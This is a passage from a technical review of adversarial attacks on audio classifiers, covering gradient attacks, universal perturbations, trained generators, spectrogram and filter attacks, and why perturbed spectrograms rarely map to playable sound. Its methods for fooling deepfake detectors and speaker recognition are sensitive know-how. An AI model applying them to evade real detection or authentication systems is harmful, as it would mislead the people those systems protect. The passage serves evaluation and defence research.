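DeepFool estimates how far the recording is from the nearest point at which the label changes. Let Z be the network's scores before it converts them to probabilities, l the current label and k a competing one. The difference between the gradients of the two scores, w = ∇Zₖ − ∇Zₗ, gives the direction in which k catches up fastest. If the network were linear, the smallest change that brings the two scores level would be

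r = (Zₗ(x) − Zₖ(x)) / ‖w‖₂² · w.

DeepFool computes r for every competing label, adds the shortest r to the recording, and repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes. A small overshoot then carries the recording across the boundary. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* uses overshoot settings from 0.005 to 0.05. In the linear example, if the current label leads by 0.16 and w consists of the 16,000 weights, r changes every sample by 0.001. DeepFool and FGSM give the same result here because all the weights have the same size. When the weights differ in size, DeepFool makes larger changes to the samples with larger weights.

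The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) treats size and success as two terms of one objective. For a target label t, it looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x + δ) − Zₜ(x + δ), −κ ).

The second term is the highest score among the other labels minus the target label's score. If "stop" scores 5 and the target "go" scores 2, the term equals 3 before multiplication by c. Once "go" scores higher than "stop", the term keeps falling until the gap reaches κ, after which only the perturbation's size matters. A larger κ produces a more confident mistake but needs a louder perturbation. The constant c sets how much weight the second term gets relative to the perturbation's size. If c is too small, the optimiser keeps the perturbation nearly silent and the attack fails. Attack software often tries several values of c and keeps the quietest perturbation that works.

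| Attack | What happens to the size | Main result to compare |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fixed: each sample moves by ε | Success rate at that ε |
| BIM and PGD | Capped: no sample moves by more than ε | Success rate at that ε |
| DeepFool | Minimised, usually in Euclidean norm | Size needed |
| Carlini-Wagner | Minimised in Euclidean norm, traded against success | Size needed, with the success rate |

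In practice the categories overlap. Xie, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling Fast and Universal Audio Adversarial Attack Using Generative Model*, imposed a maximum norm on C&W too, to compare its success rate with PGD's. An attack that tries to minimise the change also doesn't always find the minimum. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes attacking an adversarial clip a second time to recover its original label. On spoken commands, a second attack with DeepFool needed an average change of 0.011 to do this for clips altered by C&W, against 0.052 for FGSM, as expected if C&W stops just past the boundary. But clips altered by DeepFool needed 0.098, more than those altered by FGSM.

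### How much do the extra steps help?

Xie and colleagues tested these attacks on a waveform network with five 1D convolutional layers, which sorts three-second recordings of city noise into ten classes with 83.4% accuracy. Each attack had to produce a chosen label without changing any sample by more than 0.05:

| Attack | Targeted success | Time per clip |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 14.46% | 0.05 s |
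| PGD | 91.74% | 1.85 s |
| Carlini-Wagner | 92.55% | 4.69 s |
| Trained generator | 92.93% | 0.05 s |

FGSM scored barely above the roughly 10% that a zero perturbation can score with ten classes, even though it used the full permitted change on almost every sample. When Xie and colleagues allowed only 0.065 seconds, roughly one iteration, PGD fell to 10.08% and C&W to 11.42%. Exploiting the vulnerability took more than one step.

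A network can therefore look robust merely because the attack was weak. One of the six raw-audio detectors in *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* is an example. The paper reports AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake above a random genuine recording; guessing gives 0.5. This detector's AUC averaged 0.78 on clean audio across five datasets and 0.62 under FGSM, so the paper describes it as comparatively robust. Under PGD its AUC fell to 0.05, meaning it ranked the fake below the genuine recording in almost every pair.

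The average AUC of the six raw-audio detectors fell from 0.75 to 0.35 under FGSM and 0.09 under PGD, but only to 0.51 under C&W and 0.55 under DeepFool. C&W and DeepFool look for small changes, while PGD may make changes of any size up to its limit, so the higher AUCs don't mean that C&W and DeepFool are weaker attacks. The limits for FGSM ranged from 0.001 to 0.2, and at 0.2 the perturbation would be 6 dB louder than speech with an RMS of 0.1.

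The benchmark paper's audio quality figures don't show how loud the perturbations were. For FGSM with ε = 0.001, the paper reports mean squared errors between 0.0017 and 0.0098, but the error can't exceed 0.000001 if no sample changes by more than 0.001. The researchers probably measured the error on rescaled audio or on something other than samples.

### One perturbation for every recording

All of these attacks need the recording before they can compute its perturbation. A universal perturbation can be computed from a set of example recordings alone, and Abdoli and colleagues compared two ways of doing this for waveform networks.

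Their greedy method adapts an algorithm for images by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. It starts with a silent perturbation v and goes through the example recordings one at a time:

1. Add v to the recording. If the network already mislabels it, go on to the next recording.
2. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change r that makes the network mislabel x + v + r.
3. Add r to v, and cut v back wherever it exceeds the permitted size.
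4. Keep going through the recordings until v changes the label of 90% of them, or until 100 iterations have passed.

Step 2 used an attack called DDN, with 50 iterations per recording. DDN shrinks the perturbation after each success and enlarges it after each failure. The peak of v could not exceed 0.2 for untargeted attacks or 0.12 for targeted ones. In the targeted version, r must make the network assign the chosen label to each recording.

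The penalty method is closer to Carlini-Wagner, except that one perturbation has to serve a whole batch of recordings. In simplified notation, the untargeted version minimises, over the recordings x with labels y in the batch,

20 · log₁₀ RMS(v) + c · max( Z_y(x + v) − maxⱼ≠y Zⱼ(x + v), −κ ).

The left-hand term is the perturbation's level in decibels, and the right-hand term is the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. Abdoli and colleagues set c to 0.2, so adding 1 dB of noise lowers the loss if it cuts the lead by more than five points. They set κ to 40, which favours perturbations that push a recording far past the decision boundary. A change of variable based on the hyperbolic tangent keeps the perturbed samples within the permitted range. The optimiser sums the gradients over a batch, typically 100 recordings, before updating v.

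The greedy method skips a recording once the network mislabels it, however narrowly, while the penalty method keeps using every recording. Using them all should help most when the attacker has few examples, and Abdoli and colleagues found the largest advantage in that case. They also prove that the penalty method converges to a solution, but only for convex problems. Neural networks are not convex, so the proof does not guarantee the quietest possible perturbation.

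### How well do universal perturbations work?

The speech network in these experiments won a public competition on an early version of Speech Commands. It cuts each clip's 16,000 samples into short overlapping slices and passes them through twelve 1D convolutional layers and an attention layer, which gives more weight to the more informative parts of the clip. It classifies clips into 32 classes. Abdoli and colleagues computed each perturbation from 3,000 training clips and tested it on 158,537 others.

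The penalty method's untargeted perturbation changed the prediction on 87.5% of the test clips, at a reported SNR of 26.7 dB. The greedy method reached 83.4% at 28.5 dB. When the attacks aimed for a chosen label, the two methods had nearly equal success rates, averaging 85.0% and 85.5% over the 32 targets. Success rates on the test clips were only a few percentage points lower than the 90 to 91% reached on the training clips used to make the perturbations.

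Accuracy under the untargeted attack was 0.19 for both methods. Abdoli and colleagues call this close to random guessing, but guessing evenly among 32 labels would give 0.03. The competition's scoring system calculated the accuracy. If it grouped the less important words as "unknown", a change from "bird" to "cat" would count as a changed prediction but not as an error. That would also explain how accuracy could be 19.1% when only 12.5% of predictions stayed the same.

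The reported 26.7 dB is also doubtful, because the constant offset discussed earlier could have inflated it by about 20 dB. The penalty method's size limit on this network allows noise that loud. The limit was a Euclidean norm of 6, which over 16,000 samples permits an RMS of 0.047, so a perturbation at this limit would be only 6.5 dB quieter than a command with an RMS of 0.1. The success rates are good evidence that one fixed signal can disable a waveform speech classifier, but not that it can do so quietly.

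The other five networks classify environmental sounds, in ten classes. 1D CNN Rand and 1D CNN Gamma have the same overall design, but Gamma's first layer consists of fixed gammatone filters. SincNet learns the cut-off frequencies of 80 band-pass filters and follows them with two ordinary 1D layers. ENVnet-V2 and SincNet+VGG19 are the hybrids with 2D layers. Each perturbation came from 1,000 training clips, and the table gives results on 874 test clips:

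| Network | Greedy, untargeted | Penalty, untargeted | Greedy, targeted | Penalty, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D CNN Rand | 41.2% at 25.2 dB | 87.6% at 20.4 dB | 67.2% | 85.4% |
| 1D CNN Gamma | 73.7% at 22.9 dB | 85.8% at 20.6 dB | 79.5% | 88.8% |
| ENVnet-V2 | 66.9% at 25.0 dB | 83.1% at 18.7 dB | 76.7% | 87.7% |
| SincNet | 88.6% at 24.0 dB | 91.9% at 30.0 dB | 89.9% | 97.1% |
| SincNet+VGG19 | 83.8% at 26.4 dB | 86.5% at 23.6 dB | 87.2% | 89.8% |

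The penalty method has the higher success rate in every row, but against four of the networks its untargeted perturbation is also 2.4 to 6.2 dB louder. Against SincNet, the penalty method's perturbation is 6 dB quieter. On 1D CNN Rand, the greedy method changed 91.1% of training predictions but only 41.2% of test predictions because it overfitted its perturbation to the example recordings. The penalty method largely avoided this problem.

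Targeted attacks are usually harder, but here they succeed about as often as untargeted ones. Abdoli and colleagues' randomly chosen example clips suggest why. Under the penalty method's untargeted perturbation, the speech network classified "on", "eight" and "no" all as "sheila", and SincNet+VGG19 classified an engine, an air conditioner, a siren and a drill all as children playing. An untargeted universal perturbation may therefore act much like a targeted one, aimed at whichever label is easiest to impose, though a few examples can't establish a general pattern.

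These perturbations often lose much of their effect on networks other than the one they were computed for, and Abdoli and colleagues report that they do not work well when played through the air.

### A perturbation from a single clip

An attacker may not have 1,000 recordings from the right dataset, so Abdoli and colleagues picked one random training clip from each of the ten environmental classes and computed a separate universal perturbation from each clip. They raised κ to 90, ran the penalty method for 19 iterations against 1D CNN Gamma, and added each perturbation to every clip in the test set.

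On average, an untargeted perturbation computed from one clip changed 69.8% of predictions, at an SNR of 18.5 dB. The rate ranged from 56.1% when that clip was an engine recording to 79.6% when it was a jackhammer. Targeted perturbations produced the chosen label on 60.2% of clips, at 19.7 dB. One clip gives the attacker most of the effect, since using 1,000 clips raised the untargeted rate on this network to 85.8% and made the perturbation 2 dB quieter.

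The high κ is probably essential, because a perturbation that only just moves one recording across the boundary may fail on the next. A high κ gives the wrong label a very large lead, so the perturbation can still work on recordings where that lead is smaller. The experiment used only one clip per class, so the spread from 56% to 80% could come from the choice of clip as easily as from the class. It also did not compare the perturbations with random noise at 18.5 dB, which would make a network misclassify some recordings too.

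### Can a trained generator replace the search?

PGD and C&W run a new search for every recording, which takes seconds for a one-second clip. Xie and colleagues avoid this by training a generator, FAPG, beforehand. FAPG is a Wave-U-Net, a network of 1D convolutions originally designed to separate the sources in a mixed recording. It takes the clean audio samples and a target label and produces the perturbation in one pass.

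To train the generator, they add its output to a batch of recordings, run the sum through the target network and measure the error against a randomly chosen label. They then update the generator's weights using the gradient of that error plus a penalty on the perturbation's Euclidean norm, keeping the target network fixed. They clip the generator's output at 0.1 per sample at first, then tighten the limit to 0.05 for environmental sound or 0.03 for speech. Each label has its own small learned array that steers the generator, so one generator covers all ten labels in 2.44 MB, compared with 23.8 MB for ten separate generators.

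On the 1D network in the table of attacks above, the generator matched C&W's success rate and was more than 90 times as fast. That speed comparison excludes the generator's 10,000 training steps, all of which need the target's gradients, so the generator is more useful for altering many recordings than for altering one.

The speech result in the same paper is higher, at 97.77% on ten commands, but that network takes mel-frequency cepstral coefficients as input rather than samples. More recently, Bhattacharya and colleagues trained their own version of FAPG against a spectrogram transformer that classifies 35 words, and reached 80.77% in 0.015 seconds per clip. Their own codec-based generator was faster, at 0.0067 seconds. The generator mentioned earlier, with success rates of about 94%, is a conditional GAN, which trains against a second network. Its training collapsed on speaker verification,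 so they could report no result for that task.

Even a fast generator needs the whole clip before it can alter it, so it can't keep up with live speech. To attack live speech, Xie and colleagues fed the trained generator a single learned signal instead of a recording, so that its output is a universal perturbation. This perturbation made a 1D CNN Rand network output the chosen label on 86.05% of clips, almost the same as the 85.4% that Abdoli and colleagues obtained with the penalty method.

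### Can an attacker do without gradients?

If the target is a service that returns only scores, the attacker can't compute a gradient directly. Estimating one by changing each sample in turn would take about 16,000 queries per step for a one-second command. Random guessing is little better, since the attacker has to build up many small gains. In the linear example, the best of 100 random sign patterns would typically move the output by about 0.003, or 2% as far as the aligned pattern moves it.

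The early attacks on speech-command classifiers made perturbations with search methods borrowed from biology. In 2018, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered recordings, scores each by how strongly the classifier favours the target word, combines the best ones, adds random mutations and repeats. *SirenAttack* used particle swarm optimisation a year later. Each candidate moves partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best version from any candidate. Its tests covered speech commands, speaker recognition, sound events and music genres.

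Abdoli and colleagues report 87% targeted success for the genetic algorithm. This historical benchmark is weak evidence about waveform networks, because the classifier was of the same type that Xie and colleagues feed with cepstral coefficients. Gradient-free search can also fail. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, a black-box method abbreviated as LS, probably local search, succeeded on only 0.3% of spoken commands, and the researchers dropped it. The target was BC-ResNet-8, another convolutional network that works on spectrograms.

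### What have recent tests added on speech?

Recent results on waveform networks for speech come mainly from tasks other than command recognition, including speaker recognition as well as the deepfake detection done by the six detectors. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports that PGD succeeded in 100% of white-box attacks on RawNet, which identifies speakers from raw audio samples. This confirms that RawNet is vulnerable, but we can't tell from it whether RawNet is easier or harder to fool than another network that also fails every time.

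Newer work on spoken commands has mostly used other targets. Bhattacharya and colleagues attacked a spectrogram transformer in 2026, and the paper on rectifying adversarial examples used BC-ResNet-8. The 2019 experiment by Abdoli and colleagues may therefore still be the fullest published test of a convolutional network that recognises commands directly from samples. It tested universal perturbations, which are harder to find than a separate perturbation for each clip. With the same limit on perturbation size, PGD or C&W would probably fool the same network more than 87.5% of the time.

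## How are spectrograms perturbed, and how well does that fool 2D networks?

A 2D network takes a spectrogram as input in the form of an array of numbers, like a greyscale photograph, so an attacker can use image attacks on it almost unchanged. The attacks described for waveforms work the same way here, except that they change the 3,904 cells of a one-second log-mel spectrogram instead of the samples. In published tests they fool 2D networks on most clips, but it is much less clear what the altered spectrogram would sound like, or whether any sound has that spectrogram.

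### Image attacks on spectrograms

*A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models* (Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras, 2024) tests seven attacks on a network that combines convolutional layers with a recurrent one. The network classifies emotion from log-mel spectrograms of acted speech in English, German or Italian. The attacks are FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner, JSMA (which changes only the spectrogram cells that most influence the result) and two that need no gradients. All of them significantly reduced the network's performance, with only minor differences between languages or between male and female speakers.

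Facchinetti and colleagues also describe earlier work that attacked three convolutional networks for the same task. Applying FGSM to the networks' log-mel input cut the average recall per emotion from 0.8 to 0.2 as ε grew. Another early study of speech emotion found that perturbing the waveform was more effective than perturbing mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) and required smaller changes.

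*A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2019) tested AlexNet and GoogLeNet, two networks designed for photographs, on environmental sounds. FGSM, two versions of BIM and Carlini-Wagner each had an average fooling rate above 90%. Some of the inputs were sums of an STFT spectrogram, an array of MFCCs and a cross recurrence plot, which shows when a signal resembles its own earlier states. The sums were clipped to between 0 and 1. Both networks classified these arrays fairly well, but a change to the sum doesn't specify a change to any of its three parts, so it doesn't specify a change to the sound.

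### Where the comparison with pictures breaks down

Image researchers limit perturbations to changes people can't see, and some audio papers use the same standard. In *From Sound Representation to Model Robustness*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2020) require a change too small to see, and Koerich and colleagues describe their altered spectrograms in the same way. Being invisible in a spectrogram doesn't establish whether a listener would notice the change.

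If a spectrogram shows a range of 80 dB in 256 shades of grey, an attack that shifts every cell by 8 shades, a common limit in image research, changes each cell's level by 2.5 dB. If half the cells go up, half go down and the phase stays the same, the SNR is about 11 dB. This perturbation is much louder than the ones Koerich and colleagues' listeners could hear at an SNR of about 20 dB. Conversely, raising a nearly silent cell by 20 dB leaves an obvious grey patch in the picture, but the added sound may still be too faint to hear.

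*Applying Visual Domain Style Transfer and Texture Synthesis Techniques to Audio* (2019), which is not adversarial research, used a 2D network to generate a spectrogram with the same visual texture as a reference. The patterns resembled those from image style transfer but made little sense as sound.

Neighbouring cells also constrain each other, unlike pixels in an image, because no sound fills exactly one STFT cell. With the common Hann window, a steady tone at the centre of one frequency bin also appears at half strength in the bins on either side. Overlapping windows link neighbouring frames in a similar way. FGSM does not account for these links, so it may raise one cell while lowering the next.

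The complex STFT of a one-second command contains about 31,000 real numbers computed from 16,000 samples, so most arrays of that size aren't the STFT of any recording. Dropping the phase makes it easier for a sound to match an altered array, and pooling the bins into 64 mel bands makes it easier still, because the sound then has to match only 3,904 values. The distance between an altered array and a possible sound therefore depends on the representation.

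*Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (2026) points out that two distant patches of similar texture in a photograph may both be grass, while similar textures below 50 Hz and around 17 kHz in a spectrogram are unlikely to be related. Facchinetti and colleagues add that most entries in a spectrogram are close to zero, which makes the choice of scale important.

### Equal steps on linear and logarithmic scales

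An attack that moves every cell by the same amount produces very different sounds depending on whether the cells hold magnitudes or their logarithms. Here are three cells from a spoken command, first raised by 0.05 in magnitude and then by 1 dB:

| Original magnitude | After +0.05 | Change in level | After +1 dB | Magnitude added by +1 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (loud vowel) | 10.05 | 0.04 dB | 11.22 | 1.22 |
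| 0.1 (faint consonant) | 0.15 | 3.5 dB | 0.112 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 (pause) | 0.051 | 34 dB | 0.00112 | 0.00012 |

Changing each spectrogram cell's magnitude by the same amount, up or down, barely affects a vowel but adds hiss to a pause. The decreases don't offset the increases in the pause, because a magnitude can't fall below zero and nearly silent cells are already close to it.

A step of 1 dB multiplies the amplitude by 1.12 and the energy by 1.26, whatever the cell's level. The noise is therefore strongest under the vowel, which helps to mask it, and almost disappears in the pause. However, the step adds about 24 times as much magnitude to the loud cell as the linear step does. If every cell moves up or down by 1 dB and the phase stays the same, the SNR is about 19 dB for any recording, so a 1 dB limit doesn't guarantee that the change is inaudible.

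If a network takes logarithmic input, a uniform step in magnitude changes that input mostly in the quiet cells, so a paper needs to give the units of ε. Many networks also subtract the mean from their log-mel input and divide by its standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 15 dB, an ε of 0.1 allows a change of 1.5 dB. Papers on these networks need to report the standard deviation so that readers can convert ε into a change in sound.

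### Are some representations harder to attack?

In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (2022), Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich compared MFCC, STFT, mel and discrete wavelet transform (DWT) inputs to the same image network, ResNet-18. A DWT matches the signal against short waves stretched to different lengths. The environmental sound recordings came from ESC-10 (400 clips in 10 classes), ESC-50 (2,000 clips in 50 classes) and UrbanSound8K (8,732 clips in 10 classes).

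They trained a separate network for each setting, such as the sampling rate or the window length, and resized every array to 128 by 128 cells. They ran six attacks: FGSM, DeepFool, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner and two versions of BIM, one that stops at its first success and one that runs for a fixed number of steps.

The budgets were generous. FGSM and BIM started with a step size of 0.001 and could go up to any size. DeepFool had between 100 and 1,000 iterations, and Carlini-Wagner had up to 5,000 in each of as many as nine search steps. JSMA had a distortion limit, ideally below 1.5 shades of grey out of 255. The table shows the range of results across datasets and settings:

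| Input | Accuracy on clean clips | Fooling score, all six attacks | Gradient computations for Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC | 67–73% | 0.902–0.995 | 1,149–3,805 |
| STFT | 81–92% | 0.873–0.991 | 1,415–3,342 |
| Mel | 77–90% | 0.864–0.986 | 1,646–3,521 |
| DWT | 80–95% | 0.902–0.951 | 3,981–4,879 |

The researchers report the fooling rate as an area under a curve, averaged over budgets, so a score of 0.95 doesn't necessarily mean that 95% of clips fooled the network. Elsewhere they describe it as the share of altered spectrograms that the network misclassifies. For the MFCC networks, that share would include the roughly 30% of clips that those networks already got wrong.

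FGSM's success suggests that the lack of a limit on perturbation size matters a great deal. On UrbanSound8K with the longest STFT window, FGSM scored 0.990 in a single step, while Carlini-Wagner scored 0.967 with more than 3,000 gradient computations. On Xie and colleagues' waveform network, FGSM succeeded on only 14% of clips under a fixed limit, though they counted only clips that received the attacker's chosen label. The high scores on spectrograms therefore aren't good evidence that 2D networks are easier to fool.

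Esmaeilpour and colleagues' conclusion that more accurate networks are less robust holds for some of their settings, but not when we compare representations. On ESC-10, their best DWT network is slightly more accurate than their best STFT network (85.7% against 85.2%) and has a lower fooling score under all six attacks. These differences are small. DWT's clearer advantage is that Carlini-Wagner needs more computation against it, though this doesn't stop the attack.

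They also tested whether perturbations transfer among ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet when all three take the same representation as input. Across the 18 pairings for each representation, the average transfer ratio is 0.58 for MFCC, 0.62 for STFT and 0.69 for DWT. Individual ratios range from 0.48 to 0.77.

These figures probably leave out some correctly classified clips. The ratio for each network on itself is exactly 1, even though the attacks failed on some clips for every network, so the researchers may have counted only perturbations that fooled the surrogate. The attacker's task was also easy because the target received the altered array directly, so the perturbation never had to survive conversion into sound. The researchers recommend MFCCs for reducing transfer, but their MFCC networks were the least accurate. They leave speech datasets to future work.

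### One gain for each frequency band

Dettmer and colleagues restrict the attacker much more tightly. Their attack picks one gain for each mel band and applies it to the whole band from start to finish, like a graphic equaliser, rather than changing each cell separately. A different microphone or room also strengthens some frequencies and weakens others, so they see the attack as a test of robustness to realistic recording conditions.

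Let x be the original spectrogram and hᵢ the gain for band i. All gains start at 1, which leaves the spectrogram unchanged. The attack is a version of PGD that repeats this update:

hᵢ ← clip( hᵢ + α · sign( Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ ) ).

Here G is the gradient of the error with respect to the current altered spectrogram, j runs over the frames, α is the step size, and clip keeps every gain between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient for every cell, adds up the values in each band, and raises the band's gain if the sum is positive or lowers it if the sum is negative. The attacker then multiplies the original spectrogram by the new gains and repeats this until the network gives a wrong label or the steps run out.

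As printed, this rule omits part of the chain rule. Because each altered cell equals hᵢ · xᵢⱼ, the slope of the error with respect to the gain is

∂L/∂hᵢ = Σⱼ Gᵢⱼ · xᵢⱼ.

Leaving out the magnitude factor can make the attacker change a band's gain in the wrong direction. Suppose a band has magnitudes of 10, 0.1 and 0.1 in three frames, with slopes of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Under the printed rule, the slopes add up to 0.4, so the attacker raises the gain. Weighting each slope by the magnitude in that frame gives a sum of −1.94, so the attacker should lower the gain. If the software uses the published formula, correcting it might make the attack stronger.

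Dettmer and colleagues tested the attack on CNN14, a 2D convolutional network that takes 64 mel bands as input, and PaSST, a transformer that takes 128. They started with versions pretrained on a large collection of general audio and trained them further on Speech Commands, ESC-50 or NSynth, a set of 305,979 musical notes. Even small values of ε lowered accuracy on all three datasets, although the training had included random volume changes and SpecAugment, which hides random blocks of frequency bands and frames.

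PGD also outperformed random search on ESC-50, as it did on Speech Commands. The one exception was CNN14 on NSynth, which may perform poorly when the frequency balance is altered, however the attacker chooses the gains.

PGD also misses some attacks. At ε = 1, setting every gain to zero would erase the recording, but neither search found this reliably. The accuracies under attack are therefore upper limits that a better search could lower.

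Dettmer and colleagues believe they are the first to investigate such filter attacks. O'Reilly, Awasthi and colleagues had already attacked networks with optimised filters in *Effective and Inconspicuous Over-the-Air Adversarial Examples with Adaptive Filtering* (2021), but they applied the filters to the audio itself rather than to a mel spectrogram.

### Does the logarithm come before or after the gains?

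Multiplying a band by a gain acts like a filter only if the cells hold amplitudes or energies. The size of the change also depends on which of the two they hold:

| ε | Range if cells hold amplitude | Range if cells hold energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.9 to +0.8 dB | −0.5 to +0.4 dB |
| 0.5 | −6.0 to +3.5 dB | −3.0 to +1.8 dB |
| 0.9 | −20 to +5.6 dB | −10 to +2.8 dB |
| 1.0 | Silence to +6.0 dB | Silence to +3.0 dB |

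Multiplying a spectrogram by a gain after the logarithm changes loud and quiet cells by different amounts, and those amounts depend on the decibel reference. No microphone behaves this way. For example, a gain of 1.1 lowers a cell at −10 dB by 1 dB and a cell at −60 dB in the same band by 6 dB. If the software used a different reference and recorded the same levels as 50 and 0 dB, the same gain would raise the louder cell by 5 dB and leave the quieter one unchanged.

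Dettmer and colleagues call the input a mel spectrogram and treat the multiplication as filtering, but they don't say whether they apply the gains before or after the logarithm. The order matters because both networks normally take log-mel input. If the gains come first, the attack resembles a change of recording equipment, but only roughly, because neighbouring mel bands overlap. If they come afterwards, the network is still vulnerable to the altered array, but we can infer little from the experiment about microphones or rooms. The published listening examples can settle this only if the software applies the same operation to the audio as to the network's input.

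### Can training protect a network against the filter attack?

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with their correct labels, to the clean training data. Dettmer and colleagues applied this to PaSST, training a separate model for each limit from ε = 0.1 to ε = 1 on each dataset. Even training with a small ε made the models much more accurate under the filter attack, though their accuracy fell once the test ε exceeded the training ε. Models trained for large perturbations also lost a little accuracy on clean clips.

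Running the attack on every training batch made training take up to ten times as long on Speech Commands and NSynth, the two larger datasets. Dettmer and colleagues tested the trained models only against the same filter attack, so we can't assume that the models resist noise or changes to individual cells. They didn't retrain CNN14, so the experiment gives no direct evidence on convolutional networks.

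Facchinetti and colleagues describe the earlier work on speech emotion, in which researchers tried two kinds of adversarial training on convolutional networks with log-mel input. The standard kind improved performance on clean speech compared with ordinary training, so adversarial training does not always reduce clean accuracy. A version based on similarity gave better protection against attacks. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics* (2025) suggests that adversarial training may also help on clean recordings that differ from the training data.

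### What does success on an array prove?

Many attacks on speech systems perturb a spectrogram without converting the result to audio. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes one that produces a mel spectrogram to fool a speaker-recognition CNN. A successful attack of this kind shows that the part of the system after the front end misclassifies an array close to one it classified correctly. This is a real weakness, but the attack doesn't show that anyone could exploit it by playing a sound.

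For that, the attacker needs a sound whose spectrogram is close enough to the altered array to fool the network again, and a person must still recognise the original word. In 2022, Esmaeilpour and colleagues treated this as a minor difficulty, arguing that spectrograms and waveforms convert into each other without loss. But converting a waveform to the magnitude spectrograms or MFCCs in their experiments does lose information, and their own 2020 version describes the conversion to an STFT spectrogram as lossy.

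Array attacks are more informative as a worst case. Every recording's spectrogram is an array, though some arrays match no recording. So if no array within 1 dB of the clean spectrogram fools the network, no sound whose spectrogram stays within 1 dB can fool it either. An attack such as PGD can't establish this, because it checks only some of the arrays and may miss ones that fool the network. Even a complete search would leave out inaudible changes to a recording that alter some cells by more than 1 dB, for example during pauses.

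## How does an attack on a spectrogram network become a playable sound?

To play an altered spectrogram, an attacker needs a sound that has that spectrogram, and usually no such sound exists. The attacker can look for the sound whose spectrogram is closest, but this loses part of the change. Attackers can instead alter the audio samples directly, or alter a code from which a network generates samples.

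### Why does an altered array usually match no sound?

With a window of 512 samples and a hop of 256, almost every sample of a spoken command lies in two frames. Sample 4,992, for example, lies in the frames that start at samples 4,608 and 4,864. If the attacker's edit to the earlier frame would raise this sample by 0.02 and the edit to the later frame would lower it by 0.02, the two edits conflict, because the recording can have only one value at that point. Averaging them with equal weights leaves the sample unchanged, even though the attacker changed both frames in the array.

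The inverse STFT does this averaging for every sample. It turns each frame m back into a stretch of 512 samples, yₘ, and combines the overlapping stretches:

x̂[n] = Σₘ w[n − mH] · yₘ[n − mH] / Σₘ w[n − mH]²,

where w is the window and H the hop. The result is the sound whose STFT is closest to the altered array in squared error. Because the common Hann window fades towards both ends, two frames have equal weight only halfway between their centres, which is where sample 4,992 lies. At sample 5,056, the later frame has 97% of the weight, so the same two edits would lower the sample by about 0.019.

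A complex spectrogram X is consistent, as *A Flexible Online Framework for Projection-Based STFT Phase Retrieval* (2023) defines it, if

X = STFT(iSTFT(X)),

where iSTFT is the inverse STFT. If an array fails this test, the inverse STFT maps the inconsistent part to zero, as *Consistent ICA* (2020), a paper on separating mixed recordings, explains. That part may have done much to fool the network, but it leaves no trace in the sound.

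The complex STFT holds about twice as many real numbers as there are samples. If an attacker added random values of equal strength throughout it, about half of the added energy would be lost in the conversion to a waveform. An adversarial perturbation could lose more or less than that, because its values aren't random. *Adversarial Generation of Time-Frequency Features with application in audio synthesis* (2019), which is about generating sound rather than attacking classifiers, warns that a large inconsistency has unpredictable effects on the audio.

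### Keeping the original phase

An attacker who starts from a recording already has its phase. In their STFT experiments, Koerich and colleagues altered the magnitudes, attached the phase of the clean recording and applied the inverse STFT. With unaltered magnitudes, the same procedure rebuilt the music at an SNR above 90 dB, so the error's amplitude was less than 1/30,000 of the recording's. Their waveform network classified 78.49% of these rebuilt tracks correctly, compared with 77.69% of the originals, so the conversion itself did not measurably reduce accuracy.

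However, keeping the phase does not make the altered magnitudes consistent. *End-to-End Multi-Task Denoising for joint SDR and PESQ Optimization* (2019), a paper on removing noise from speech, notes that an altered spectrum generally no longer matches the STFT of the sound made from it.

Negative magnitudes cause a further mismatch. If an attack lowers a cell from 0.02 by 0.05, the network receives −0.03. The inverse STFT treats this as a magnitude of 0.03 with the opposite phase, so the cell ends up stronger than before the attack.

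An attacker therefore needs to compute a new spectrogram from the rebuilt sound and check that it still fools the network. Koerich and colleagues report their spectrogram network's accuracy on the altered arrays but not on spectrograms recomputed from the rebuilt audio, so we don't know how much of the attack on that network survived the conversion. They used the rebuilt audio to test their waveform network instead.

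### Estimating a missing phase with Griffin-Lim

When the phase is unavailable, the usual solution is the Griffin-Lim algorithm, published in 1984. *GLA-Grad++* (2025), which uses it for speech synthesis, describes a loop with two alternating corrections:

1. Give every cell its target magnitude and a random phase.
2. Turn the array into sound with the inverse STFT.
3. Compute the STFT of that sound. The new array is consistent, but its magnitudes have moved away from the targets.
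4. Keep the new phases, restore the target magnitudes and return to step 2.

Suppose the target magnitude of one cell is 5 and step 3 gives 2.4 + 1.8j, which has a magnitude of 3. Step 4 multiplies both parts by 5/3 to get 4 + 3j, which has the right magnitude and the same phase. With A for the target magnitudes, a full round is

X ← STFT(iSTFT(A · X / |X|)).

*Signal Reconstruction from Mel-spectrogram Based on Bi-level Consistency of Full-band Magnitude* (2023) describes this as alternating projections, first onto the arrays with the right magnitudes and then onto those that correspond to an actual sound.

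The algorithm settles where small changes no longer reduce the mismatch in magnitude, but a different phase might still fit better. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) tested it on signals of only 16 or 32 samples and kept the best of ten random starts. The algorithm still recovered the signals less consistently than the paper's own method. Both methods had trouble when the hop was large, because the frames share fewer samples and constrain each other less.

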